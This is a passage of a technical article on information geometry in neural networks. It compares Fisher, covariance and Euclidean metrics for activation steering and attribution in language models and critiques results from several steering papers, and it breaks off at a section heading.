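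These theorems don't determine which distribution to use. The derivation above used the distribution over the next word in one context. A researcher who cares only whether the answer begins with "yes" or "no" could merge the vocabulary into a few groups and compute the Fisher metric for those. Lengths under the merged metric are never greater than under the original, as *Information Geometry for the Working Information Theorist* (2023) explains, and they stay the same only if merging loses no information about the parameters. Some displacements that are long under the next-word metric would therefore have little or no length under the yes-or-no metric.

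### When covariance and Fisher metrics disagree

Suppose a hidden layer has two units, with gradient q = (1, 1), data covariance S = diag(4, 1) and Fisher metric G = diag(9, 1). The first unit varies more in the data, with a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, and the prediction is also more sensitive to it. For each metric, the table gives the shortest displacement that raises the score by 1, and the length of that displacement under all three metrics.

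| Metric | Displacement | Squared Euclidean length | Squared length under S^(-1) | Fisher cost ½vᵀGv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 1.25 |
| Data covariance | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.68 | 0.20 | 2.90 |
| Fisher | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.45 |

If the target is r instead of 1, the displacements are multiplied by r and the last three columns by r², so the comparison also holds for changes small enough for the KL approximation.

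The covariance metric shifts the Euclidean displacement towards the first unit, because large changes in that unit are common. The Fisher metric shifts it towards the second, because changes in the first affect the prediction more. Steering with the covariance displacement would produce more than six times the KL divergence of steering with the Fisher one, and more than twice that of adding the raw gradient. But the Fisher displacement would poorly describe how high-scoring activations differ from low-scoring ones in the data, because they differ mainly in the first unit.

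The Fisher and covariance corrections can also go in the same direction. With G = diag(1, 9), the Fisher displacement would be (0.9, 0.1), which is on the same side of the Euclidean displacement as the covariance displacement.

The raw gradient falls between the two only because of the stored coordinates, but S and G disagree however the units are rescaled. Multiplying a unit by 10 multiplies its variance by 100 and divides its entry in G by 100, so their product stays the same. Here the products are 36 and 1, which are the squared Fisher lengths of a one-standard-deviation change in each unit. The two metrics would give the same displacement for every gradient only if these products were equal.

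## Is the Fisher metric free of coordinate choices in practice?

Finding the shortest displacement under the pullback Fisher metric requires the inverse of G = JᵀHJ, which often doesn't exist because some nonzero displacements leave the prediction unchanged and so have zero Fisher length. The metric is then degenerate, and G^(-1)q is undefined without a rule for handling those displacements. The usual rules rely on a second metric, nearly always the Euclidean metric in the stored coordinates.

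We can still use a degenerate metric G to measure a given displacement v, because computing ½vᵀGv does not require inverting G. The difficulty arises when we use G to choose v.

### Two classes, one direction

Consider a classifier with two classes and logit z(x), so that the probability of the first class is p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Let g be the gradient of z. A small displacement v changes the logit by g·v, and the resulting KL divergence is about ½p(1 − p)(g·v)². Since (g·v)² = vᵀggᵀv, the Fisher metric is

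G = p(1 − p) ggᵀ.

Every column of G is a multiple of g, so G has rank one. With n features, the displacements v with g·v = 0 form an (n − 1)-dimensional space, and all of them have length zero under G. Apart from the factor p(1 − p), G is the metric that Salek and Enguehard proposed for paths between inputs.

Suppose the clinic's output f = 2h + 0.05w is the logit of a diagnosis, and we want to raise it by 0.7 with as little KL divergence as possible. Growing by 35 cm does this, and so does gaining 14 kg. Every displacement v with g·v = 0.7 has the same Fisher length, so the Fisher metric provides no basis for choosing among them.

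Programs commonly replace the missing inverse with the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse G⁺, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of G and leaves the zeros alone. Here

G⁺ = ggᵀ / (p(1 − p)‖g‖⁴), so G⁺g = g / (p(1 − p)‖g‖²).

The result points along the raw gradient, so scaling it to reach the target gives the Euclidean step found earlier. Nearly the whole change is in height if the clinic records height in metres, but most of the rise comes from weight if it uses centimetres.

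Damping replaces G by G + αR, where R is a positive definite reference metric. For this classifier,

(G + αR)^(-1)g = R^(-1)g / (α + p(1 − p) gᵀR^(-1)g).

For two classes, the natural gradient step points along R^(-1)g, the direction of steepest increase under R, whatever the value of α. The Fisher metric affects only the length of the step. If R = I, the step follows the raw gradient g. If R is the data covariance metric S^(-1), the step follows Sg, the pattern of Haufe and colleagues.

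### More classes

Adding the same number to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so at most K − 1 independent changes in the scores affect the output of a classifier with K classes. *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds* (2024) and *Geometry of Singular Foliations and Learning Manifolds in ReLU Networks* (2024) study the Fisher metric on a network's inputs, which they call the "data information matrix", and prove that its rank is at most K − 1. For a classifier of ten digits with 784-pixel images, the metric therefore assigns zero length to every change within a subspace of at least 775 dimensions. For ResNet-50, which sorts images of 150,528 numbers into 1,000 classes, the rank is less than 0.7% of the number of input dimensions.

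*FRInGe* applies a damped Fisher metric to image classifiers of this size. It moves an image step by step towards one for which all classes are equally probable, and adds up the attributions along the way. The reference metric combines λI and γLᵀL, where L measures how abruptly neighbouring pixels differ, so rough updates count as longer than smooth ones. Martino and Tschiatschek, who developed the method, acknowledge that damping, smoothing and a limit on the Euclidean length of each step make the path depend on how the input is represented.

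Their experiments suggest that the smoothing matters a good deal. On all six networks, versions without smoothing scored worse on average when the researchers restored pixels in order of attribution, with either the Fisher or the Euclidean metric. A faster variant merges all classes except the predicted one, which reduces the Fisher metric to rank one. Without smoothing, its steps would follow the raw gradient of the log-odds, by the formula above. With smoothing and separate tuning, it beat the full method on three of the four main pixel tests, in each case on five of the six networks. Good scores on those tests apparently did not require the finer Fisher geometry of the full method.

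### What the pseudoinverse assumes

For a general degenerate G, suppose v is the cheapest displacement that reaches a target, so that Gv = μq. If k is a displacement of length zero, then Gk = 0, and v + k satisfies the same equation at the same cost. The pseudoinverse selects the solution that is at right angles to every such k in the Euclidean sense. For this solution, Pythagoras' theorem gives

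‖v + k‖² = ‖v‖² + ‖k‖²,

so it is the solution of least Euclidean length. Wang and colleagues defend this choice for steering on the ground that k costs nothing only to second order, and a large k could change the prediction in ways that the approximation misses. This is a good reason to keep k small, but deciding what counts as small still takes a metric.

The argument also assumes that q·k = 0 for every k of length zero. Otherwise, some displacement changes the score without affecting the prediction. Suppose our two-class network has a hidden layer, where g is now the gradient of the logit with respect to the activation, and a probe β reads some unrelated property. Split β into a part β∥ along g and a part β⊥ at right angles to it. Moving along β⊥ raises the probe's score at no Fisher cost, which is ideal for steering. But the pseudoinverse discards β⊥ and returns a displacement along g,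 which does alter the prediction. Damping gives

(G + αI)^(-1)β = β∥ / (p(1 − p)‖g‖² + α) + β⊥ / α,

and the last term dominates when α is small. In this case two standard ways of repairing the same metric recommend displacements almost at right angles to each other.

### Same effect, different parameters

Dependence on coordinates may be harmless if it affects only displacements that don't change the model's output. van Oostrum, Müller and Ay (2022), in *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems*, argue this for training models with more parameters than they need. In their example, the output is the sum of two parameters, x = a + b, and the objective is x². At a = 2 and b = 1, every step v whose entries add up to 6 solves Gv = q, and the pseudoinverse returns (3, 3). Replacing the parameter a with a/2 changes the step to (4.8, 1.2), measured in the original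 parameters. Both steps change x by 6.

van Oostrum and colleagues prove that this holds for every smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse, as long as the steps are infinitesimal. Finite steps generally lead to different outputs, as they do for natural gradients without any degeneracy. They argue that invariance of the model's behaviour is the kind that counts, since a model's performance depends on its outputs and many parameter settings give the same ones.

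For training, this seems right. Attribution is different because the researcher reads the entries themselves. Ranking a and b by step size gives a tie in one version and a ratio of four to one in the other. In steering, the argument covers only the prediction for which G was computed. A displacement that doesn't affect the next word in one context may change later words, or the next word in another context.

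The result doesn't extend to damping, which van Oostrum and colleagues mention as common practice for large networks but leave outside their paper. To see what damping does, take R = I and write qᵢ for the component of q along the i-th eigenvector of G, which has eigenvalue λᵢ. The damped step has components

qᵢ / (λᵢ + α).

Where λᵢ is much larger than α, the damped component qᵢ/(λᵢ + α) is nearly that of the natural gradient. Where λᵢ is much smaller, it is nearly qᵢ/α, a multiple of the raw gradient. For example, if the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.0001 and q has the components (1, 1, 1), the undamped step is (0.01, 1, 10,000), and damping with α = 1 changes it to about (0.01, 0.5, 1). None of these eigenvalues is zero, so the components that damping suppresses affect the prediction. Changing the reference metric therefore generally changes the step's effect on the output as well as how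 we write the step down.

### Measured spectra in language models

A language model usually has far more possible next words than hidden dimensions, so the K − 1 bound does not force G to be degenerate at a hidden layer. But G can still be close to degenerate. Wang and colleagues computed all 768 eigenvalues of G at four layers of GPT-2 Small, in 100 contexts per layer. They report the condition number and an effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after dividing them by their sum. If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k. The medians were:

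| Layer | Condition number | Effective rank | Share of 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 million | 18 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 71 million | 29 | 3.7% |
| 9 | 50 million | 117 | 15.2% |
| 11 | 49 million | 131 | 17.1% |

The eigenvalues span almost eight orders of magnitude, so which of them count as zero is a matter of judgement. Using a pseudoinverse therefore requires choosing a cutoff, just as α has to be chosen.

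Both measures compare G with the Euclidean metric. Changing coordinates can give G very different eigenvalues, and can make them all equal if G is invertible. The comparison still has some basis here because Wang and colleagues worked in the residual stream, where the coordinate changes that the architecture permits don't affect either measure.

For Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4,096 hidden dimensions, the median effective ranks were between 3 and 6, or less than 0.2% of the dimensions. These figures are not comparable with those for GPT-2 Small, because computing the whole of G took too much computation for the larger models. Wang and colleagues instead used a randomised algorithm to find a 50-dimensional subspace with large eigenvalues, and did the calculations inside it. This limited the effective rank to at most 50, whereas it was above 100 at two layers of GPT-2 Small. The condition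 numbers, from about 3,000 to 120,000, leave out the smallest eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues conclude that the subspace contains essentially all of the metric, but a spectrum computed inside the subspace can't establish that.

The restriction also affects steering. The subspace keeps the directions to which the prediction is most sensitive, but the shortest step under the Fisher metric that changes a score by a given amount relies heavily on the directions to which the prediction is least sensitive.

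### How strong the damping is

A fixed value of α has different effects in different units. If we multiply all activations by t, G is divided by t² and q by t, so a fixed α becomes stronger relative to G when t is above 1. Wang and colleagues set α to the median positive eigenvalue of G instead, which is also divided by t². Then

(G/t² + αI/t²)^(-1)(q/t) = t(G + αI)^(-1)q,

which is the original displacement in the new units. Rotations are harmless too, since they change neither the eigenvalues nor the identity matrix.

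Their program modifies this step before applying it, because the damped direction can have such a small component along q that reaching a target takes impractically large steps. It keeps only the part of the damped direction at right angles to q and combines that part with q in fixed proportions. The final step normally makes a Euclidean angle of 60 degrees with the raw gradient on the larger models and about 73 degrees on GPT-2 Small, so the Euclidean metric enters through this angle as well as through the damping.

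*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, by Dario Picozzi, instead sets α relative to the largest eigenvalue, typically at a hundredth of it. This damping can be much stronger. On GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues fall by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so the median is probably far below a hundredth of the largest. Picozzi finds that the leading eigenvalues at the output fall roughly in inverse proportion to their rank. If that pattern continued, only about a hundred directions would have eigenvalues above α, and in the rest the reference metric would outweigh the Fisher metric. Two researchers can therefore both report using a damped natural gradient even though their steps contain very different shares of the raw gradient.

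### Converting the reference metric

Damping becomes independent of linear coordinates if the researcher converts R along with G. With R' = A^(-T)RA^(-1) and the same α,

(G' + αR')^(-1)q' = A(G + αR)^(-1)q,

by the same cancellation as for an invertible metric. Picozzi's rule for α fits this scheme, because it defines the largest eigenvalue relative to R, as the greatest ratio of vᵀGv to vᵀRv. This ratio doesn't depend on the coordinates.

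Picozzi tested the formula on the final activation of Pythia-410M before the unembedding, using 12 prompts and changes of coordinates with condition numbers up to 100. When R changed with the coordinates, converting the new step back reproduced the original direction with a relative error of at most 7.4 × 10^(-13), which is rounding error. Algebra already guarantees this result. When the program instead used a fresh identity matrix as R in the new coordinates, the median error was 1.23 and the smallest was 0.54, where an error of 1 means that the difference is as long as the original. These large errors show that the reference metric strongly influenced the step at a damping level that Picozzi uses in practice, although their size depends on the transformations in the test.

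The table compares the practices under an exactly linear change of coordinates. "Same" means the same displacement after conversion, and the pseudoinverse row assumes that q·k = 0 for every k of length zero.

| Practice | Rotation | Uniform rescaling | Stretching or mixing coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | Same | Same | Can change, but with the same first-order effect on the prediction |
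| Fixed α, R = I | Same | Changes | Changes |
| α tied to the eigenvalues of G, R = I | Same | Same | Changes |
| α tied to the eigenvalues relative to R, R converted | Same | Same | Same |

Converting R makes the calculation consistent, but someone still has to choose R in the first coordinate system. Picozzi states this and uses the identity matrix in the model's stored coordinates for the main experiments. The architecture supports that choice in the residual stream, but would not support it among neurons or for a table of heights and weights.

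R could also come from something that transforms correctly when recomputed in the new coordinates, such as the data covariance or the average of G over many contexts. Averaging can fill in missing directions, because a displacement that leaves one prediction unchanged may alter another. But it would not help the clinic. Its linear model has the same gradient for every patient, so the average Fisher metric still has rank one.

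## What changes when language models are steered with a Fisher metric?

Steering a language model with a Fisher metric may have fewer side effects than steering with the raw gradient, even when the metric relies partly on a reference metric. Adding a probe β to an activation is the type mismatch described earlier, because β is a covector and the activation is a vector. To avoid this, Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which adds the probe to another covector.

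### Dual steering step by step

The softmax supplies a suitable covector, the average unembedding vector γ̄ from the derivation of the Fisher metric. It depends on the final hidden state λ through the word probabilities p(y), so we write it as

φ(λ) = Σ p(y) γ_y.

Each γ_y is a covector, so φ(λ) is one too. Dual steering then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(λ₀) for the current hidden state λ₀.
2. Add a multiple of the probe, which gives φ(λ₀) + tβ.
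3. Find the hidden state λ for which φ(λ) equals this sum, and use it in place of λ₀.

If a developer re-encodes the hidden state as Aλ and adjusts the unembedding vectors to match, φ and β are both multiplied by A^(-T). The three steps still give the same prediction, but adding β directly to λ₀ generally gives a different one than it did before the re-encoding.

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "father", "mother" and "friend", with unembedding vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The male–female probe is the vector for "mother" minus the vector for "father", β = (1, 0), and we want to make "mother" as likely as "father".

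| | Change in hidden state | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Probe added to the hidden state | (2.08, 0) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Dual steering | (2.08, −1.50) | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Adding the probe to the hidden state raises the score of "friend" as much as that of "mother", because both have a first coordinate of 1. Dual steering changes the average unembedding vector from (0.2, 0.1) to (0.55, 0.1), which moves 35 percentage points of probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves "friend" unchanged. It can do this exactly because, with three words in two dimensions, each average corresponds to only one set of probabilities. Real vocabularies have far more words than the hidden state has dimensions, so the average doesn't determine every probability.

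For small steps, dual steering reduces to a formula from earlier sections. The Fisher metric H of the final hidden state is the derivative of φ, so a displacement u changes φ by about Hu. Setting Hu = εβ gives

u = εH^(-1)β,

which has the direction of the cheapest displacement under H. Longer paths bend because H depends on the prediction. In the example, the first small step points along (1, −0.89) and the last along (1, −0.5).

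Park and colleagues also interpolate between pairs of contexts. At the midpoint between the hidden states for "a black dog" and "a white dog", their image model tends to predict a black-and-white dog, which fits both captions. Using the midpoint between the two values of φ instead gives a prediction closer to an even mixture of black dogs and white dogs.

The third step can fail because φ(λ), a weighted average of the unembedding vectors, cannot lie outside the region they enclose. A confident prediction puts φ(λ) close to the edge of that region. If the model gives nearly all its probability to "father" and "uncle", for example, H contains almost no variation in the direction of "mother". Park and colleagues therefore take many small steps and replace H with H + αI, where α = 0.005, which adds the Euclidean metric as damping. The damped steps first spread the probability over more words,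 so that later steps can reach the concept.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Park and colleagues prove that dual steering changes the prediction as little as possible for steps of any size. Among all hidden states λ with β·λ = c, it finds the one that minimises KL(P_λ₀‖P_λ), the divergence of the new prediction from the original one. The derivative of this divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the minimum it must be a multiple of β, so φ(λ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

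This result concerns the whole prediction. To extend it to the off-target part, the theorem makes the same factorization assumption as the one by Wang and colleagues, for pairs of words such as "father" and "mother". The total divergence is then

m · KL(concept) + KL(off-target),

where m is the probability of all paired words before steering. If the probe also gives the exact log-odds of the concept, the first term is the same for every λ with β·λ = c. Minimising the total therefore minimises the off-target term.

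In practice, the probe was accurate on natural text but became less accurate as steering moved hidden states away from those that natural text produces. When Park and colleagues compared steered and natural hidden states with the same probe value, the steered states usually had lower log-odds for the target concept.

### Experiments on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues tested dual steering on the language model Gemma-3-4B, using contexts from 10,000 web texts. They assembled more than 300 word pairs for four concepts: three changes of verb form and a switch from English to French. They kept contexts in which the three most likely next words all came from the same side of these pairs and had a combined probability of at least 70%. They also steered MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images. Here images took the place of words, and the concepts included yellow to green for drawings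 of shapes and carrot to broccoli for photographs.

Each run continued until the target concept reached a probability of 99.99%. The researchers tracked the total probability of the word pairs, the off-target KL divergence and changes in the ranking of off-target words. Dual steering did better than adding the probe to the hidden state on all three measures, but the paper presents the results as curves, so the average improvement is hard to state in one number. The paper also gives examples of errors that dual steering avoids. After "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", steering Gemma towards third-person verbs should turn "maintain" into "maintains", but adding the probe moved a good deal of probability to "to". For the caption "a photo of one cat", adding the probe to steer MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog made a picture with both animals the top match.

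The choice of probe complicates the comparison. One probe was the difference between average values of φ for the two sides of a concept, which is a covector. The other was the difference between average hidden states, which is a displacement, so adding it to a hidden state involves no type mismatch. Adding it often worked well, keeping the total probability of the word pairs steady and the off-target divergence low. Dual steering with this probe still preserved the ranking of off-target words better, even though it used a displacement as a covector.

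### FishBack at intermediate layers

People usually steer at intermediate layers, where Wang and colleagues' FishBack method uses the pullback metric G = JᵀHJ and the covector q = Jᵀβ. At the final layer, the Jacobian J is the identity, and the direction G⁻¹q becomes the small step of dual steering.

The three concepts are changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" or "ran". For each, Wang and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B in 50 or 100 contexts per layer, until the new form made up 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the total probability of both forms. They compared methods only at the same target in the same context. To measure off-target change, they removed the concept's words, rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and computed the KL divergence between the distributions before and after steering.

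The table shows the median ratio of each method's off-target divergence to FishBack's, with FishBack's win rate in brackets. For the two 8B models, the table covers only the early and middle layers.

| Compared with | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (difference of average activations) | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| ActAdd (difference between two prompts) | 6.52 (94%) | 3.50 (85%) | 2.93 (85%) |
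| ITI (probes on attention heads) | 2.01 (80%) | 3.08 (78%) | 3.61 (88%) |
| ReFT (trained direction) | 2.67 (87%) | 2.20 (71%) | 1.93 (70%) |
| Representation Surgery (fitted affine map) | 1.97 (81%) | 2.75 (77%) | 2.11 (75%) |
| FishBack with G = I | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of the baselines in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The row for G = I is the best evidence about the metric because it changes only the metric. The improvement comes from taking steps with greater Euclidean length. FishBack's steps make a fixed angle with q, so for the same first-order rise in the probe's score, they are twice as long as the raw gradient step on the 8B models and 3.3 times as long on GPT-2 Small.

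The last row compares FishBack with whichever baseline did best in each case. This is a demanding comparison, because a user could find the best baseline only by trying them all, and FishBack lost to it in about a third of cases.

The ratios exclude cases where either method missed the target. At layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, ActAdd reached only 13% of the targets. On Qwen3-8B, the version with G = I reached 23–36% and FishBack reached 68–75%, so the ratio of 2.45 comes from a small and possibly unusual set of cases. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raw gradient advances too slowly on this model. But the two versions have the same component along q and should advance equally fast to first order, so the difference is probably due to nonlinear effects.

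### Where the advantage disappears

Most of FishBack's advantage disappears at the deepest layers tested on the 8B models, about three quarters of the way through the network. There, FishBack was significantly better in 1 of 18 combinations of concept and comparison method on Llama-3-8B and 2 of 18 on Qwen3-8B, and the difference from G = I was no longer significant. But on GPT-2 Small, all 18 combinations were significant at the deepest layer.

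Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a flatter Fisher metric, whose eigenvalues differ less than at early layers. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B better than Llama-3-8B. On Llama-3-8B, the condition number hardly changes between the middle layer, where 10 of 18 combinations were significant, and the deepest layer, where only 1 was.

The fixed angle may also have contributed. At the deepest layers, the damped Fisher direction was typically about 35 degrees from q on Llama-3-8B and 30 degrees on Qwen3-8B, but the program applied a step at 60 degrees. For a fixed component along q, the sideways distance is proportional to the tangent of the angle, so a 60-degree step goes about 2.5 times as far sideways as a 35-degree step and 3 times as far as a 30-degree step. Under a quadratic cost, going more than twice as far sideways as the optimum is worse than not going sideways at all, so FishBack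 may have overshot at these layers. However, damping favours short steps, so the best angle under the Fisher cost alone could be larger than these measurements suggest.

Another test used H itself at the intermediate layers, without carrying it back through the Jacobian. This runs without error because the residual stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer. Off-target divergence was 1.35–2.72 times FishBack's on GPT-2 Small and 1.41–3.56 times on Qwen3-8B, with no significant difference on Llama-3-8B. On GPT-2 Small, the identity matrix did better than H at three of the four layers, so a Fisher metric from the wrong layer can be worse than the Euclidean metric.

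### Differences of averages are already displacements

Wang and colleagues describe CAA and ActAdd as steering under a flat metric. That description fits adding a probe, but CAA and ActAdd add a difference between activations, which is already a displacement. If we re-encode the layer and recompute the difference, CAA still makes the same change to the prediction. As shown earlier, the difference of averages has the same direction as a least-squares probe converted with the data covariance. Comparing against CAA therefore tests the Fisher metric against the data covariance, and only the version with G = I tests it against the Euclidean metric.

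A difference of averages is a displacement of the right type, but to second order it produces at least as much KL divergence as a step along G^(-1)q that changes the probe's score by the same amount.

Adding a displacement δ to the final hidden state minimises the divergence with the two predictions in the opposite order. Park and colleagues show that, among hidden states with a given value of δ·φ(λ), λ₀ + tδ minimises KL(P_λ‖P_λ₀). When this divergence splits into a concept term and an off-target term, the weight m is the probability of the paired words after steering. Lowering m reduces the divergence, so steering can move some probability to unrelated words.

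### What the off-target measure leaves out

FishBack is evaluated on KL divergence, the same quantity it minimises. Wang and colleagues argue that testing three concepts is enough, because they prove that the Fisher step never produces a larger KL divergence than the Euclidean step for any concept. The theorem concerns small steps and the exact Fisher direction, so the experiments add useful evidence that the advantage holds with larger steps and approximations. But neither the theorem nor the experiments show that a lower KL divergence means better text.

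The evaluation also measures only part of the divergence. It rescales the probabilities of the remaining words to add up to 1, which hides any probability that moves between those words and the concept's words. In the example with "father", "mother" and "friend", the only remaining word is "friend", so both methods would have an off-target divergence of zero, even though one method more than tripled the probability of "friend". Park and colleagues' measure would detect this increase.

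Like Park and colleagues, Wang and colleagues accepted a context only if the three most likely next words were all forms from the concept's pairs, with a combined probability of at least 70%. The reported ratios therefore describe changes in how the remaining 30% or less is divided. The selection rule contradicts Wang and colleagues' reply that their measure captures most of the off-target divergence because the concept's words have only a small share of the probability in their contexts.

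Verb forms suit the method unusually well because the vocabulary contains matching pairs and a single word can show the concept. Honesty and refusal have no such pairs and emerge over many words. A metric computed for one next word is also not guaranteed to work for later ones. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* addresses part of this problem by averaging the metric over reference prompts, and reports that the resulting updates transfer to new prompts.

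### Geometry fitted to activations

Other researchers estimate a geometry from a model's activations on ordinary inputs. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days and months, the curve formed a loop. They then steered the model from one answer to another, either along the curve or in a straight line.

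Their main measure is how far the model's predictions stray from a similar curve fitted to its ordinary predictions, averaged over the path:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The relation also held in reverse to some extent. A search for activations that would make the predictions follow their ordinary curve produced paths that resembled the activation curve more than a straight line did. The R² was 0.77 for days of the week, compared with 0.42 for the straight line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24.

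Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering along the curve as following a shortest path under a metric that multiplies the identity matrix by a larger number where activations are rare. The direction of steepest increase at each point is still the raw gradient, so this metric changes the route of a long path but not the direction of a small step. They also define a metric from the model's predictions, using a Jacobian to pull distances between probability distributions back to the activations. For small changes, the distance they use matches the Fisher metric up to a constant factor, computed over the concept's words and a single group for all other words. Since this metric is degenerate, they add a multiple of the identity.

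Both paths begin and end at the same activations, so the results concern only the predictions in between. The two lines of research differ on what those predictions should be. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday makes Tuesday and Wednesday likely on the way. Dual steering is meant to move probability directly from the starting word to the target, and an evaluation of off-target change would count the probability given to Tuesday as leakage. Wurgaft and colleagues, however, consider a direct jump unnatural. Which is better depends on whether the user wants the intermediate answers. Neither view is a reason to prefer the straight line when it gives unrelated words more probability than any day or month, as it sometimes did near the midpoint.

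In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) use fitted geometry to steer behaviours, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking. They map activations to a space of polynomial features, move between the averages of two classes there, and convert the result back to an activation. They leave unchanged the part of the activation that the fitted surface doesn't capture. On Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, they report better control than linear steering for multiple behaviours. In synthetic data with adjustable curvature, the advantage grew as curvature increased.

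Their evidence that real activations are curved is weaker. They train autoencoders on the activations and divide the shortest-path length between two points by the straight-line distance between their latent codes. A ratio of 1 is supposed to indicate flat space. But the path length is in the units of the activations and the distance between codes is in the units of the latent space, so a ratio above 1 doesn't show that the space is curved. If the decoder multiplied every code by 10, the space would be flat and the ratio would be 10. If a linear decoder stretched some directions more than others, the space would still be flat, but the ratio would vary between pairs of points.

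### Steering towards behaviours and rewards

Steering can fail for reasons that have little to do with the metric. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested CAA on 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. CAA worked on average, but its effects varied between questions and were unreliable for many behaviours. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences in the training examples pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative examples were well separated along their average difference. If no single direction separates the examples, the probe is a poor guide to the behaviour, and the Fisher metric only helps change the probe's score with less change to the model's output distribution.

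*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Fisher metric with rewards instead of probes. Its method, MISVO, adds a displacement u to the final hidden state at each position in a response. It generates a batch of responses, scores them, adjusts the displacements to raise the expected reward, and repeats. A penalty proportional to uᵀH̄u limits how much the predictions change, where H̄ is the average of H at that position over the first batch. The penalty only measures the size of a given displacement, so H̄ doesn't have to be invertible.

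The optimiser still uses the Euclidean metric, because it adds a gradient to u at each update. If the reward gradient stayed constant and H̄ were invertible, many updates would bring u to a multiple of H̄^(-1) times that gradient. But the method makes only 16 or 32 updates, with a learning rate of 0.1, so u stays close to a multiple of the raw gradient in directions where H̄ is small, much as it would with damping.

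Entesari and colleagues tested MISVO on four models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The tasks were answering questions in a way that a reward model preferred and writing programs that passed tests. They compared MISVO with AISP, another way of steering the final hidden state, and with best-of-N, which generates the same number of responses without steering and keeps the best. They report that MISVO had the highest average in six of seven settings, tying with best-of-N in one of them at 73.3% of program tests passed. In the seventh, AISP scored 11.07 and MISVO 10.80.

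A smaller experiment varied the penalty, using 100 questions and the smallest model. The divergence in the table is the KL divergence from the original model, summed over the positions in a response.

| Method | Reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Best-of-N | 8.89 | Not applicable |
| Penalty on the KL divergence itself | 8.49 | 120.1 |
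| Euclidean penalty | 8.39 | 0.92 |

The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by more than two thirds compared with no penalty, without lowering the reward. The 0.29 gain in reward is small compared with the standard deviation between questions, which is more than 3. The reward model that guided the steering also scored the results on these questions, so even a clear gain could partly reflect that model's errors.

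The comparison with the Euclidean penalty provides little evidence about the effect of the metric. A divergence of 0.92 means the Euclidean penalty almost prevented steering, and a weaker one might have allowed a higher reward. The experiment would have to vary the strength of both penalties and compare rewards at equal divergence to separate the effect of the metric from that of penalty strength.

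## Can a metric predict the cost of an intervention and rank features better?

A fair comparison of two steering methods holds the effect on the target equal and compares the side effects. For small steps, the Fisher metric predicts the ratio of those side effects before anyone steers the model. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* derives and tests this ratio for the raw gradient and the damped natural gradient, and uses the same metric to rank a model's features.

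### The predicted cost ratio

Let q be the gradient of the target score with respect to an activation, and G the pullback Fisher metric there. To raise the score by r, a step in the direction u must be v = ru/(q·u). Its KL divergence is about

½vᵀGv = ½r² · Π(u), where Π(u) = uᵀGu / (q·u)².

Π(u) is the cost of the direction u per unit of squared effect. The raw gradient step has u = q, and the damped natural gradient step has u = (G + αI)^(-1)q. For the same r, the raw gradient therefore costs

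Π(q) / Π((G + αI)^(-1)q)

times as much. The target r cancels, and the formula has no parameters to fit to data once the researcher has chosen α.

Without damping, the ratio is (qᵀGq)(qᵀG^(-1)q) / (qᵀq)². In the earlier example with q = (1, 1) and G = diag(9, 1), this is 2.78, which matches the ratio of the Fisher costs found there, 1.25 and 0.45. Damping with α = 1 lowers the ratio to 2.65. Very strong damping brings it close to 1, because the damped step then points in almost the same direction as the raw gradient.

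If M and m are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of G, the undamped ratio lies between 1 and (M + m)²/(4Mm). The example reaches the upper limit because q is split evenly between the two eigenvectors. With q = (1, 0), both steps would have the same direction and the ratio would be 1. Wang and colleagues measured condition numbers of 49–95 million in GPT-2 Small, which put the upper limit above 12 million. The actual ratio depends on how q divides among the eigenvectors, so the condition number alone is a poor guide to it.

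The ratio also depends on the coordinates, because the raw gradient step depends on them. If the model stores three times the first unit's activation, G becomes the identity matrix and the ratio in the example falls from 2.78 to 1. A large ratio means that the Euclidean metric in the stored coordinates is far from the Fisher metric. Picozzi intervenes on the residual stream, where the coordinate changes allowed by the architecture don't affect the ratio if α is tied to the largest eigenvalue.

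### Testing the prediction on 11 models

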